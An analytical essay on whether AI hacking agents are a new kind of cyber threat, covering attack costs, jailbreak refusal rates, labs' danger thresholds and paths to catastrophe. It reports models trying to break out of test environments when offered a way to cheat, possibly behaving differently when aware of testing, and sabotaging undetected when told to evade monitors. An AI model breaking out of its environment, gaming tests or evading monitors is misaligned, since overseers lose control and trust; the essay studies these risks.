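Other defences don't depend on the attacker's lack of skill. A capable model can't guess a random code any better than a simple script can, and knowing that a page requires a login doesn't give it access. Reasoning helps most where the defence relies on a flaw being hard to find or exploit, as much of today's software does.

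### Who can attack, and at what cost?

People with little skill could rent or download attack tools long before AI agents. These tools often fail when a target differs from what their makers expected, and an unskilled user can't fix the problem, but an agent may be able to. In the login-theft campaign that Google described in September, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, campaigns of this scale and speed usually come from larger groups with more resources. This is good evidence that one attacker can do the work of a team, but it doesn't show that the same tools would give a beginner an expert's abilities.

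The campaign that Unit 42 reconstructed has the same limitation. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin's security centre (UT Austin RSOC), describes its operator as an opportunist, not a state programme, who built the system from freely available parts. But he also broke into systems by hand, so he was not a beginner.

A beginner also has to persuade a model to help. When OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get around their safeguards against hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even a refusal rate of 91.5% may not stop someone who keeps asking. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99%.

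Real requests aren't independent, and an intrusion takes much more than one answer. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, so repeated asking may lower a customer's chances of getting an answer. The attacker again has to succeed before being blocked, this time by the company that supplies the model.

The Morris worm had already removed fatigue, one of the human limits in the last test. But an attempt that costs tens of dollars makes it worth attacking organisations that a skilled person would have ignored. UT Austin RSOC goes further, arguing that an AI attacker doesn't consider whether a community college is worth an afternoon, "because the afternoon costs nothing". That exaggerates, since Unit 42's agent apparently kept its search small to save computing power.

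People who order an agent to attack still have reason to fear arrest, because using an agent doesn't protect them from prosecution. Morris was convicted, and in Unit 42's case, an agent's mistake exposed the operator to researchers. An agent can't be deterred this way, so the threat of arrest has no effect if a program attacks without being asked, though its developer still has to worry about lawsuits.

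The shortage of skilled people has probably limited attacks more than any of these. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks that a human team can do only so fast: choosing targets, writing exploits, running several campaigns at once and replacing tools that defenders have discovered. A worm escapes those limits because it needs no judgement, while a skilled team has judgement but can't be copied. An agent can have some judgement and also run in a thousand copies. Each of these abilities existed before, so their combination is the strongest reason to call the threat new in kind.

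### Do the basics still work?

Google's analysts used the words "significant threshold" in the title of their November report on an attack that AI apparently ran without people. Their chief analyst, John Hultquist, had told ITPro earlier in the autumn that AI agents would create "a scaled, faster adversary" and that criminals would favour attacks "faster than we can respond to". His argument is about speed and scale, which are differences of degree, but they become a difference in kind for a defender who needs an hour to respond to an attack that takes ten minutes.

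Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, draws the opposite lesson from the same acceleration, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the best defence is still "nailing the fundamentals first". The record of real attacks mostly supports him. Ordinary settings stopped Unit 42's agent. UT Austin RSOC accordingly tells universities to require a login on every internet-facing service and to find the servers that departments have set up without telling anyone.

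But Abbott was speaking in December 2025, before the strongest of the current models existed. Patching quickly doesn't stop an attack on a zero-day. Other basic measures help, such as restricting what each account can reach and keeping backups offline. An organisation that relies mainly on patching is therefore more exposed than one that assumes some attacks will get in.

Government bodies have also had to adjust their expectations. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make intrusions more effective and efficient, but thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google found the automated system in 2026. The forecast may still be correct, because that system used flaws that already had patches and so may not count as "advanced". AISI's misjudgement about Zero Energy is harder to excuse on a technicality.

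Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hacking involves both kinds of task. It is often easy to check whether an intrusion worked, but profiting from it may require judgement about money, people and timing, and the cryptocurrency thieves' agents earned nothing.

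They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For a hospital, that would mean being able to treat patients while its computers are down, whatever the cause. This advice is sound even if the threat turns out to be an old one moving faster. OpenAI makes a related argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It thinks defenders have an advantage that may be brief, and wants them to use it on decades-old problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

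### How AI companies define the most dangerous level

OpenAI's safety rules distinguish new threats from existing ones. Under the 2025 rules quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a model with "High" capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a "Critical" one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways". Severe harm counts as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

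OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions for hacking, and a model that meets either one reaches Critical. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The second condition very closely matches the attacker that people fear, but it doesn't require the model to learn from one attempt to the next.

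OpenAI's models moved up this scale quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that their score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that the company warned that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks possible. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On September 1 it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had both met the Critical threshold, according to the OpenAI document quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

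OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a model rated Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, these must be in place during development as well as before release. The ratings describe what a model can do with suitable tools and access, whereas an ordinary customer gets a more restricted version. OpenAI also rates its own models, and has an interest in finding its safeguards good enough.

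Those safeguards have to cover attacks that the model starts by itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests that imitated the original set-up, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none of them. That is a large improvement, unless the newer model recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra.

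Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, but the models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when testers told it to evade monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at avoiding detection in some tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework.

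The other two companies use different scales. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for AI that automates the work of top research teams. None of these is based on hacking skill, although sabotage could involve hacking. A model could therefore match GPT-6 Astra at hacking without crossing any of them. Anthropic's Mythos models have been among the strongest in AISI's tests, so the difference is more in the policies than in the models.

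Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level but not the threshold itself. That judgment is a poor guide to Google's newest models, which reflect another year of progress.

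### From costly to catastrophic

All these thresholds measure ability, but a very able attacker may still do limited damage. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, is usually considered the most expensive cyberattack so far, at about $10 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at roughly twenty times that amount.

Harm on that scale could come from many victims sharing one flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of shutting down in a given week. If the shutdowns are independent, about ten hospitals shut down in a typical week, and there is practically no chance that even 100 do. If all 1,000 depend on one piece of software that has a 1% chance of failing each week, the average is still ten a week, but there is a 1% chance that all of them shut down together. Hospitals can normally send patients elsewhere when ten of them shut down,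 but not when all of them do.

In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Attackers look for other software that many organizations depend on. ITPro reports that a group called TeamPCP tampered with open-source packages so that AI assistants recommended malicious components to developers. An attacking program that learns makes shared software more dangerous because what it learns from one copy works on the rest.

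A brief outage of an essential service can cause injuries or deaths. Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. An outage lasting weeks would stop water pumps, fuel deliveries and eventually hospital generators. Causing one that long generally requires damaging equipment or attacking repeatedly to undo the repairs.

The third route is an attacker that spreads and pays for its own operation. Its spread depends on how many new machines each hijacked machine leads to before somebody cleans it. Suppose each one takes over a new machine every ten days on average. If owners clean machines after nine days, each leads to 0.9 others, and an outbreak that starts with 100 machines dies out after reaching about 1,000 in total. If cleaning takes eleven days, each leads to 1.1 others and the outbreak grows. The fiftieth round alone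 adds nearly 12,000 machines, if enough vulnerable ones remain.

Such an attacker also needs access to a capable model, and most victims' computers are too weak to run one. If an attempt costs $50 and one in a hundred succeeds, each success has to bring in $5,000 on average for the attacker to break even. The attacker can avoid that cost by stealing computing power. In April 2026, Google's investigators found an intruder running AI workloads on powerful chips in hijacked cloud accounts, at the victims' expense. Symantec similarly discovered an agent built to run on other people's AI services. Both approaches depend on the owners not noticing, which becomes less likely as the use grows.

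### Why earlier forecasts of disaster failed

People have predicted devastating cyberattacks for over thirty years, and the damage has usually fallen short. Bahrami and colleagues describe cyber operations as "universally feared, doctrinally prioritized, yet operationally underwhelming". When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it launched cyberattacks meant to cripple communications and energy, but they were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. When such attacks have helped an army, the attacker was far stronger than its opponent and other forces decided the outcome. For example, Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela, but special operations teams carried out the mission. Cyber espionage, by contrast, has a long record of success.

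One explanation, which the paper takes from the researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, is that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. The Morris worm was fast, and its author lost control of it within hours. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2009, was carefully aimed, but it wasn't guaranteed to destroy particular machines at a particular time.

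Bahrami and colleagues argue that most of these limits come from the people doing the work, so AI can remove them. That is convincing for the number of campaigns an attacker can run, but less convincing for limits that come from the target. An attack still reveals the flaw it uses, which defenders can then fix, and a change to the victim's network can still ruin a carefully prepared plan. Bahrami's company builds AI hacking agents and Chang's sells security products, so both benefit if governments take the argument seriously, though that doesn't make it wrong.

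No cyberattack in the 38 years since the Morris worm has caused harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition, but that record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been constant, the record would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 7.6% a year, at the 95% confidence level. People who expect AI to change things also dispute that the chance is constant.

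Bahrami and colleagues' most specific prediction is that damage that is reversible in each single case can become lasting if new damage arrives faster than people can repair it. They therefore propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of repair. If specialists can restore 20 organisations a day, ten attacks a day would cause only short outages. At 30 attacks a day, the backlog would grow by ten organisations a day and reach 300 after a month. AI could speed up some repairs, such as rebuilding servers from backups, but it can do much less about a damaged power transformer, which may take more than a year to replace.
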